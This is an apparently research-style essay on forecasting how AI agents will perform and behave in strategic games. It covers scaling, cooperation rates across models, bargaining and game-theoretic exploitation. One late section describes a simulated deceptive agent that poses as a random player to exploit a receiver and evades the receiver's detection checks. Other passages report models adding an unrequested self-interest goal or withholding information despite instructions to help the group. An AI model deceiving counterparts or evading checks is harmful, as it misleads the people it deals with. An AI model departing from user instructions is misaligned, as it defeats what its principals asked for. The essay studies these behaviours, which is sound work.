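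Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens per session to work on 14 open-ended problems in areas such as algorithm design and machine-learning research. Several agents at first gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four were gaining less than that at the largest budgets. At that stage, starting afresh would have used the tokens better than continuing. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

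In a programming contest that ran for days, the top ten human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook both agents in the comparison, whose progress had slowed. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem as they work on it.

These problems have no opponent, so the 400-point rule doesn't carry over to strategic games. A negotiator can't make ten offers and keep the best one, because the other side remembers all of them. An agent could rehearse privately first, but if it misjudges what the other side wants, a hundred rehearsals may all favour the same bad offer. The slowdown is probably more relevant. Working out an opponent's habits over a long series of games also requires learning along the way, and a forecast shouldn't assume that a larger token budget will provide that learning.

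### Two-stage forecasts

Most models have never been tested on any given strategic game, but many have a general ability score, so a forecaster can work in two stages. The forecaster first projects general ability from training compute or release date, usually with a straight line, and then converts the projected ability into a score on the game using an S-curve fitted to existing models.

An error in projected ability changes the forecast score most in the middle of the S-curve. On the earlier example's curve with a ceiling of 100, overestimating ability by half a generation produces a forecast of 62% when the true score is 50%, but 97% when the true score is 95%.

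Pimpale and colleagues checked the method by backtesting, which means using only earlier data to forecast results that are already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from a trend fitted to all the groups before it. They tried two measures of general ability. One was an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The other was a combined benchmark score, the single number that best captures the differences among models across many tests. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

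| Input | Directly to the task score | Through the Elo rating | Through the combined benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-stage forecasts beat the direct one when the input was release date, but going through the Elo rating made the forecast much worse when the input was training compute. Few models counted as the best of their time, so some of these differences may be noise. Even the smallest error, 8.2 points, is about twice the gap between the two S-curves one generation ahead in the earlier example (95% and 91%). The benchmarks covered skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions, and none involved an opponent.

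A method that works one generation ahead can fail badly further ahead. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used older AI models as judges and points of comparison to predict how models from early 2026 would do in science. The prediction error was 0.25 on the study's scale with models from late 2025, 0.47 with models from early 2025, and 10.39 with models from 2023. Predictions from newer models to older ones also got worse as the time gap grew. These results are a reason to distrust good short-range backtests as support for a forecast several generations out, although the method doesn't fit a curve to scores.

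The reliability of a projection also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked the estimates against later models. For four of six tasks, the relationship stayed fairly stable over time, and compute predicted the best attainable score almost exactly. Strategic games could resemble those four tasks or the other two.

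General ability and strategic skill may also be correlated partly because both improve over time. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounted for about half of the variation among models in the main general ability factor. That factor explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. After the researchers adjusted every benchmark for release date, its share fell to 59.6%, a smaller drop than the threshold they had set in advance. Much of the factor remained, but some of it reflected all the benchmark scores rising over the same period. If developers had started training models on games while general ability was rising, the two scores would rise together, and a two-stage forecast would go wrong as soon as developers stopped training on games.

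The second stage can also fail when a forecaster applies it outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticised forecasts that convert scores on Epoch AI's general ability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, into the length of task that an AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the forecasts rest on tasks that a computer can grade, while the companies' estimates come from messier everyday work. But a forecaster would make the same jump in going from small games with fixed payoffs to actual negotiations.

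### How long a generation takes

The example with 50%, 73% and 88% has no dates, so the forecast of 98% two generations later could be for next year if those generations take eight months, or for the end of the decade if they take four years. A curve fitted directly to release dates hides the assumption about pace. With a two-stage forecast, the forecaster can change the pace without refitting the link between ability and task score.

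Recent estimates of the pace differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. *METR Time Horizons* discusses estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of task that models can complete. That length used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. Among models released from 2024 on, it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year.

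The most dramatic estimate comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

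The size of the jump depends on the fit. METR now puts it at about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Suppose "three generations ahead" means the amount of progress that used to take three years. The table shows how long that much progress would take at each of the new rates.

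| Measure | Speed-up | Time for three years of progress at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times | 19 months |
| Length of task that models can complete | 2 times | 18 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times (range 4 to 10) | 5 months (range 4 to 9) |

For strategic skill, the last row is probably the least useful, because reasoning training happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the pretraining loss. A forecast based on that loss would have missed the difference in reasoning depth between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but general capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for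 its attempts at a task.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, though it can forecast how strong a model will be right after pretraining. The article includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

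Lower loss could still lead to greater skill later, since a better base model may give reinforcement learning more to work with, and the effects could take a while to appear. So far, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in 2026. In a research note from 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Getting better at this could raise test scores while loss barely moves, so the two measures needn't speed up together.

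The fast stretch also may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research progress at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that account. If that account is right, loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up, and extending the steep line for several years would be a mistake. The sample of unseen code was also small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during the period. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

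The pace at the frontier can also differ from the pace at any one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast as before in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the companies adopted at different times.

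Staggered changes like these would affect the gap between agents, and so who wins. Suppose two companies' agents start level and both gain 100 Elo points a year. If one company doubles its pace a year before the other, its agents will be 100 points ahead at the end of that year and should score 64% in head-to-head play. Once the second company doubles its pace too, the gap stays at 100 points.

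## Why skill may not show in how an agent plays

Agents may get better at finding the equilibrium move but play it less often. Suppose today's agents can find it in 73% of test games and play it in 60% of those, while agents two generations from now can find it in 98% but play it in only 40% of those. Equilibrium play would then fall from 44% to 39% of all games, ignoring lucky guesses. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate agents' disposition to play the equilibrium move as well as their ability to find it, and that disposition may not follow any trend.

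### Ability and disposition

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a 2026 paper on measuring AI systems, calls dispositions "propensities". It introduces tests for four of them, including risk aversion, and reports that adding the results to capability scores improved predictions of how well a model would do a task. A model can have too much or too little of a propensity, whereas more ability should only help. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit for the propensity, while a capability test item needs only a difficulty level.

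An agent's moves in a game often reflect both its skill and its disposition. In each round of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Backward induction leads to defection in every round. But against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, the most possible. A skilful and entirely selfish player would therefore look cooperative until the last round, so its move in that round is better evidence of its disposition than its average rate of cooperation.

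### Cooperation across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. The models differed more in how often they cooperated than in strategic depth. Across ten cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for strategic depth, from games such as the two-thirds game, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The standard deviation divided by the mean was about 0.5 for cooperation and 0.11 for depth.

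The two models at the extremes also met different opponents. Affonso ran the expensive models only against fixed programs, once per combination, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to, but in only 31% of those GPT-5 Nano was responding to. If Opus's opponents had cooperated as rarely as Nano's, and Opus had reacted to each move in the same way, it would have cooperated about 32% of the time. This probably overcorrects, because programs like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a cooperative player. But the models also reacted very differently to the same move. After an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Nano 2%.

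Between generations, cooperation fell in OpenAI's Mini models, from 50% (GPT-4o) to 39% (GPT-4.1) to 6% (GPT-5), but rose in Google's Flash models, from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 29% (2.5) to 57% (3). Neither trend looks safe to extrapolate, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. A company that replaced a purchasing agent based on GPT-4o Mini with one based on GPT-5 Mini could get an agent that cooperates about an eighth as often.

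Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, when nobody can retaliate, compared with roughly 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54% in round nine to 0% in round ten, as a selfish player facing tit-for-tat should. Affonso's design can't rule out that the Claude models failed to apply the logic of the last round. That seems unlikely, since this logic takes only one step of reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cooperated in 59% of last rounds, followed several levels of reasoning in Zhang and Sarkar's games.

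### Reasoning models and shared projects

The best evidence that skill does affect disposition comes from public goods games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each of four players 100 points to keep or contribute to a shared pot. They doubled the pot and split it equally, so a player who contributed 100 points got only 50 of them back. Each model played this single-round game 100 times. The table shows the results beside those for the three pairs that Affonso tested with and without reasoning.

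| Models | Test | Cooperation without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | One-round public goods game | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | One-round public goods game | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | One-round public goods game | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | One-round public goods game | 99% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | Affonso's cooperation games | 40% | 39% |
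| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Affonso's cooperation games | 29% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Affonso's cooperation games | 31% | 37% |

DeepSeek's pair of models appears in both tests, and reasoning shifts its results in opposite directions. Affonso's cooperation games are repeated, so a model that thinks ahead has a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have in a single round. Reasoning raised the depth scores of all three of Affonso's pairs but changed their cooperation by six points at most.

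Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it had to work through 15 steps before choosing. The model wrote the steps itself. In one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions had not set that aim. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model adding a goal that the instructions left out. If so, a clear instruction from a user could reverse that part.

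*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found a similar split in a 15-round game among seven copies of a model. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The four standard models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings: 9.3 tokens on low, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

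Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in that study, at 18.7 tokens out of 20. In Affonso's games, the same model cooperated only 20% of the time, and did so more often after an opponent defected than after one cooperated. A disposition measured in one laboratory game may not carry over to another, let alone to a real negotiation.

The reasoning models in both public goods studies date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. These models responded mainly to the opponent's moves and reputation, and their behaviour in the last round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. They also almost always cooperated in a control game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Older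 models without reasoning training did so less reliably, so some of their apparent unwillingness to cooperate was probably a failure to understand the game.

Some models also fail to cooperate when selfishness would gain them nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sharing, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. When a program answered all requests for information, o3 completed 95% as many tasks as perfect play would. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the figure was 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% and 99% on the same two tests.

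The second test may exaggerate unwillingness, because o3-mini scored 17% on it but had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version of the game. Still, general ability explained only 2.5% of the variation in group results among the eight models Yadav and colleagues tested. A small bonus for sharing also led several of the reluctant models to cooperate.

### Model size and the cost of playing

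Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play each other in five games. Size had a weak positive correlation with payoffs (0.37) and a negative one with "net gain" (−0.54). The second figure doesn't mean that larger models played worse, because net gain includes the price of running the model:

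g = (v + λ(1 − c)) / (1 + λ)

Here v is the payoff and c is the cost of the tokens, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on cost. Mammadli and colleagues set λ to 1, so low cost makes up half the score. In a game where two firms decide how much to produce, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher payoff than Llama 3.1 8B (0.489 against 0.404) but a lower net gain (0.657 against 0.698). The larger model has the higher net gain when λ is below about 0.5. For a company negotiating a large contract, the cost of tokens is trivial, so λ should be close to zero.

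Payoffs don't isolate skill either. In the game of Chicken, each player either dares or swerves, and the worst outcome is for both to dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Its payoff was 0.70, against about 0.87 for each of the others. A forecaster who plotted payoff against size would find a dip at 8 billion parameters because that model dared so often. None of the ten models was at the frontier, so the study is also weak evidence about how size affects the best agents.

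### Predicting a particular model

A user can try to set an agent's disposition with an instruction, but the effect is hard to predict. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions.

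One possible reason is that "rational" can mean two things when the other player may reason the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let p be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under standard game theory, this argument fails because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so the models may be making something like this calculation.

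In the study, the researchers also used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in others, with an average R² of 0.51. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error at 0.51 is still √0.49, or 70%, of what it would be from guessing the average. If a model's cooperation rate typically varies by 30 percentage points between scenarios, the prediction would typically miss by about 21 points, or about 16 in the best-predicted case, which had an R² of 0.70.

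Calibration scenarios are useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an existing model. They are much less useful for forecasting, because nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a predecessor's results can be misleading, as the changes from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini show. The same model can also behave differently under different conditions of use. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no record of earlier rounds and 25% of the time with a record of 80 rounds, while Gemma 3 12B stayed close to 100% throughout.

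### Whether training for results will override developers' choices

One view is that optimising agents for results will make them more disposed to equilibrium play. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and a developer that trains agents to bargain will probably reward them for the surplus they obtain. Customers may add to this pressure by dropping agents that lose money to others. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, so a customer comparing the two would have preferred o1. Yet all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

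However, the most profitable play isn't always the equilibrium. Against opponents that retaliate, training for profit should produce play like Gemini 3 Pro's, which cooperates until the last round. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection would earn less than half as much against tit-for-tat. If the agents don't know when their interactions will end, lasting cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

The other view is that developers choose dispositions through training. The four larger Claude models that Affonso tested all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept contributing to the public good when it reasoned. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training on written principles explains the consistency, but the data can't establish the cause. Affonso also reports that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does.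 Most of that effect is the gap between Anthropic, whose models averaged 55%, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which all averaged between 28% and 34%. OpenAI's own models ranged from 1.5% to 54%, which looks more like a side effect of training than a deliberate choice.

An experiment could help decide between the two views. A developer could give several copies of one model the same training in cooperative conduct, follow it with different amounts of reinforcement learning for profit, and then measure cooperation in single-round games and last rounds. If the first view is right, cooperation should fall as the amount of profit training grows, and fall again if the developer restores it and resumes that training. If the effects of a modest amount of cooperation training survive a great deal of profit training, developers can choose whether their agents cooperate.

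Outsiders can look for the same pull by tracking how often released models cooperate in the last round. If the pull is strong, that rate should approach zero for every developer's models over the next few generations. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were already at 0% and GPT-4.1 was at 1.5%. But the rate rose from 32% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, each based on about 90 games.

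## What a deeper reasoner can gain from a shallower one

Even if a future agent is able and inclined to use every advantage it finds, its winnings will still depend on the game and on its opponent's mistakes. In some games, a player who reasons ten levels deep earns no more than one who stops at two, and in others the deeper player earns less.

### How exploitation works

A player exploits an opponent by modelling how the opponent plays, predicting the next move, choosing the best response, and updating the model after each move. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, always playing paper gains 0.25 points a round from the player who favours rock, and further reasoning cannot increase that gain. Against an opponent who picks all three moves with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average, so reasoning at any depth gains nothing.

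Finding a pattern takes time. Over 30 rounds, the player who favours rock chooses it 15 times on average, but a perfectly random player chooses it at least 15 times in about 4% of cases. Acting on the pattern is also risky, because an opponent who notices a run of paper can switch to scissors.

| Strategy | Average gain while the opponent favours rock | Worst average result if the opponent adapts |
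| --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 5/9, rock 2/9, scissors 2/9 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3, no scissors | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

Mixing random play with "always paper" produces the 5/9 strategy. Dropping scissors instead doubles the gain for the same risk. Researchers find such hedges by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts most. Here, the strategy without scissors is best for any p between 2/3 and 8/9.

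*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) applied this idea to Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker. Against one opponent, a hedge with p at one half captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure of a full best response. The harder problem was learning enough about the opponent. Twelve of the test opponents made small errors spread over many decisions. A program that waited for strong evidence never tried to exploit any of the twelve, while a program that responded immediately to a partial model lost 0.66 chips a hand to one of them.

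Li and Huang's own program hedges less as evidence accumulates, and across 24 opponents it gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious program. Before using a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and it rejects the strategy if the amount exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model of an opponent can therefore reduce the program's gain but can't push its expected loss past the limit. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) describes a similar guarantee. In a larger version of Leduc, though, short matches often gave too little evidence to confirm an opponent's errors. The safety check also works only in games small enough for a computer to search completely, which rules out most negotiations.

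### The limit in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a simple bound limits what the stronger player can win. Let x be the stronger player's strategy, y the weaker player's, and u(x, y) the stronger player's average payoff. The value of the game, v, is the average payoff that the stronger player gets if both play an equilibrium. No strategy can do better against y than the best response to y, so

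u(x, y) − v ≤ max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v = exploitability of y

Reasoning depth doesn't appear in this formula. The weaker player's mistakes limit how much the stronger player can gain, and the stronger player reaches that limit only by knowing exactly what those mistakes are. A player at equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, which is why *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing program, calls equilibrium play "perfect defence". A weaker agent can therefore be safe without catching up with the stronger one. If a new version cuts its exploitability from 0.25 points a round to 0.05, even an ideal opponent can win only 0.05 points a round.

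The bound doesn't hold in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly align. In the earlier example of the internet provider and the customer, buying is part of one equilibrium and low quality is part of the other. If the customer buys and the provider supplies low quality, the customer gets 0, although either equilibrium would have given her at least 1. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

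Players in mixed-motive games can still guarantee themselves a payoff, but often a small one. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, constant defection guarantees 10 points, while mutual cooperation would give each player 30. Much of what a skilled player can gain there comes from getting the other side to cooperate, which benefits the weaker player too. Hedging also protects less in these games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends hedging to them by assuming that an opponent who departs from the model plays a best response, which covers a selfish opponent but not a spiteful one.

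### Reasoning past the other players

In the two-thirds game, a player who reasons too deeply can lose. Suppose nine players all guess 33, the level-1 number, and a tenth player must choose a guess.

| Tenth player's guess | Two thirds of the average | Distance from the tenth player's guess | Distance from 33 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 (level 2) | 21.3 | 0.7 | 11.7 | Tenth player |
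| 15 (level 3) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 12.2 | Tenth player |
| 10 (level 4) | 20.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | Tenth player |
| 7 (level 5) | 20.3 | 13.3 | 12.7 | The other nine |
| 0 (equilibrium) | 19.8 | 19.8 | 13.2 | The other nine |

A player who reasons at level 3 or 4 wins the same fixed prize as one at level 2, and a player who reasons at level 5 or higher loses. A player who can reason to level 10 does well here only by recognising that the others stopped at level 1. The tenth player can still win despite a fairly large error because everyone else chose the same number. In a group with more varied guesses, like Nagel's, somebody else's guess will often be close to the target, so the player needs a much more accurate model of the others.

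### Bargaining between competent players

A competent opponent leaves much less to exploit, so other advantages decide the split in bargaining. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the standard case, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. There is no limit on the number of rounds, and each rejection causes a delay. A dollar received one round later is worth d1 dollars today to player 1 and d2 dollars today to player 2. The value is close to 1 for a patient player.

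Let x be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting a round to make the next proposal. That gives 1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives player 1's share as the first proposer:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

| Player 1's patience (d1) | Player 2's patience (d2) | Player 1's share |
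| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 34.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% |

When both players are equally patient, player 1 gets slightly more than half because it goes first. A modest difference in patience shifts the split by 16 to 18 percentage points. For an agent acting on a user's behalf, patience probably depends more on the user's deadline than on the model, so a weaker agent whose user can wait may get the better deal.

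Outside options can also override the formula. Suppose the sum is $100 and both players have a patience of 0.9, so the formula gives player 2 $47.37. If player 2 could leave for $30 elsewhere, the split wouldn't change, because the threat to leave for less isn't credible. If the alternative were worth $60, player 1 would have to offer $60.

If player 2 doesn't understand the game and would accept $20, player 1 can gain an extra $27.37. But once player 2 can solve the two equations, player 1 gains nothing more by reasoning much more deeply. However, Rubinstein's model assumes that each side knows the other's patience, which real negotiators usually have to infer. A player who can manipulate those inferences may gain even from an opponent who calculates perfectly.

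### Deceiving an opponent who can't model the deceiver

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of manipulation in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 10%. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

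The receiver knows about two kinds of simple sender. Selfish senders start with very low offers and raise them after a rejection, as long as they can keep a minimum share of 10% or 50%. Random senders make random offers. The receiver does best by rejecting low offers from a selfish sender to get higher ones, but accepting any offer from a random sender, because rejection won't change its behaviour.

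A deeper sender that can simulate the receiver pretends to be a random sender. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The deeper sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other particular sequence of the same length. The receiver therefore doesn't treat the run as suspicious and keeps accepting. The deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

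The receiver can defend itself without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks. One measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink the record of offers, since a repetitive record shrinks more than a random one. The other compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned from the kind of sender it thinks it faces. If the sender fails the checks for every kind the receiver knows, the receiver rejects all further offers. In a zero-sum game, it instead switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed result.

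The deeper sender could predict when these checks would trigger, so it kept pretending to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But no setting was best against every sender. Under strict settings, the checks often misclassified a truly random sender as a deceiver, and the receiver lost nearly all its income. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half even against the deceiver that accepted a 10% share.

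This simulation is close to a best case for the deeper player. The sender knew exactly how the receiver reasoned, while the receiver could not represent a sender who was pretending. People and language models have read about bluffing and can suspect it without working out the details.

A cruder rule, rejecting every offer below 40%, might also have worked well. Against a random sender, whose offers average 50%, the receiver would lose only about 5% of a unit per round. A deeper sender of either type that foresaw the rule would offer 40%, since it could still keep more than its minimum. The rule works only if the sender believes the receiver will stick to it, and a receiver doesn't need deep reasoning to gain from such a commitment.

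### Machines with unequal memory

Another way to compare unequal players is to limit how much they can remember. Game theorists model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states.

*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) studies a repeated game in which two machines each show 0 or 1. One wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. A larger machine can assume that its opponent is a particular smaller machine, play the winning moves against that machine, and try another guess after a loss. Once it has guessed correctly, it can win every remaining round.

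There are n^(2n+1) × 2^n possible machines with n states, or about 10^24 when n is 10, so guessing even a small opponent's design could take a huge number of tries. Makarov reduced the number by noticing that the larger machine has to guess only what its opponent does while losing. That leaves at most n × 2^(n+1) possibilities, or 20,480 when n is 10. In the general result, a machine with about 2^n states, times a factor that grows much more slowly, can beat every n-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds. No machine with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do this when n is large. Each state added to the weaker machine therefore roughly doubles the number of states the stronger one needs.

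In repeated zero-sum games, having more memory than an opponent helps little unless the advantage is exponential. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that the larger machine's advantage disappears as both machines grow if its size is only a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its square or cube. In Neyman's proof, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the smaller machine picks a random sequence of n moves in advance and repeats it forever. Any single plan for predicting the sequence has an exponentially small chance of doing noticeably better than the value of the game. A larger machine with m states can hold at most m such plans, so it needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of including one that works.

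The advantage of a larger machine grows gradually with its number of states. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that in the matching game against a k-state opponent, a machine with about 1.999^k states does almost as well as one with more than 2^k. They also conjecture that even a player with unlimited memory gains no advantage in matches shorter than about k log k rounds.

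These numbers don't translate into a language model's parameters or tokens, but the smaller machine's defence also applies to language models. Neyman notes that the zero-sum problem becomes trivial if machines can randomise as they play. In the matching game, a one-state machine that flips a coin each round can't lose on average, however much memory its opponent has. An agent that can call a random-number generator has the same protection in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium it knows.

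Memory limits have a different effect when both players could gain from cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players without such limits defect in every round. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that limits on the players' complexity can make cooperation an equilibrium. In the simplest case, a player is a machine with fewer states than there are rounds, so it can't cooperate steadily while counting to the last round and defect only then. Neyman's result also covers much larger machines, as long as their size is at most a fixed power of the number of rounds. Once both machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is again constant defection, so greater ability on both sides can reduce what both earn.

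The weaker player may even do better than the stronger one. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* analyses repeated games between a finite machine and a player with no limits. The unlimited player has a strategy that is best whatever machine it faces, and the weaker side can sometimes use this predictability to "blackmail" it. For example, it could choose a machine that cooperates only on terms that favour the weaker side, knowing that the unlimited player will learn the terms and accept them. This fails in zero-sum games, where the unlimited player can hold the machine to the minimum payoff it could have guaranteed itself.

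### When greater ability makes the outcome worse

An agent can also lose because others change their behaviour in response to its ability. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, compared learners with larger and smaller sets of strategies. A learner with more strategies can always do at least as well if everything else stays the same, but it may do worse if the other players respond to its added options.

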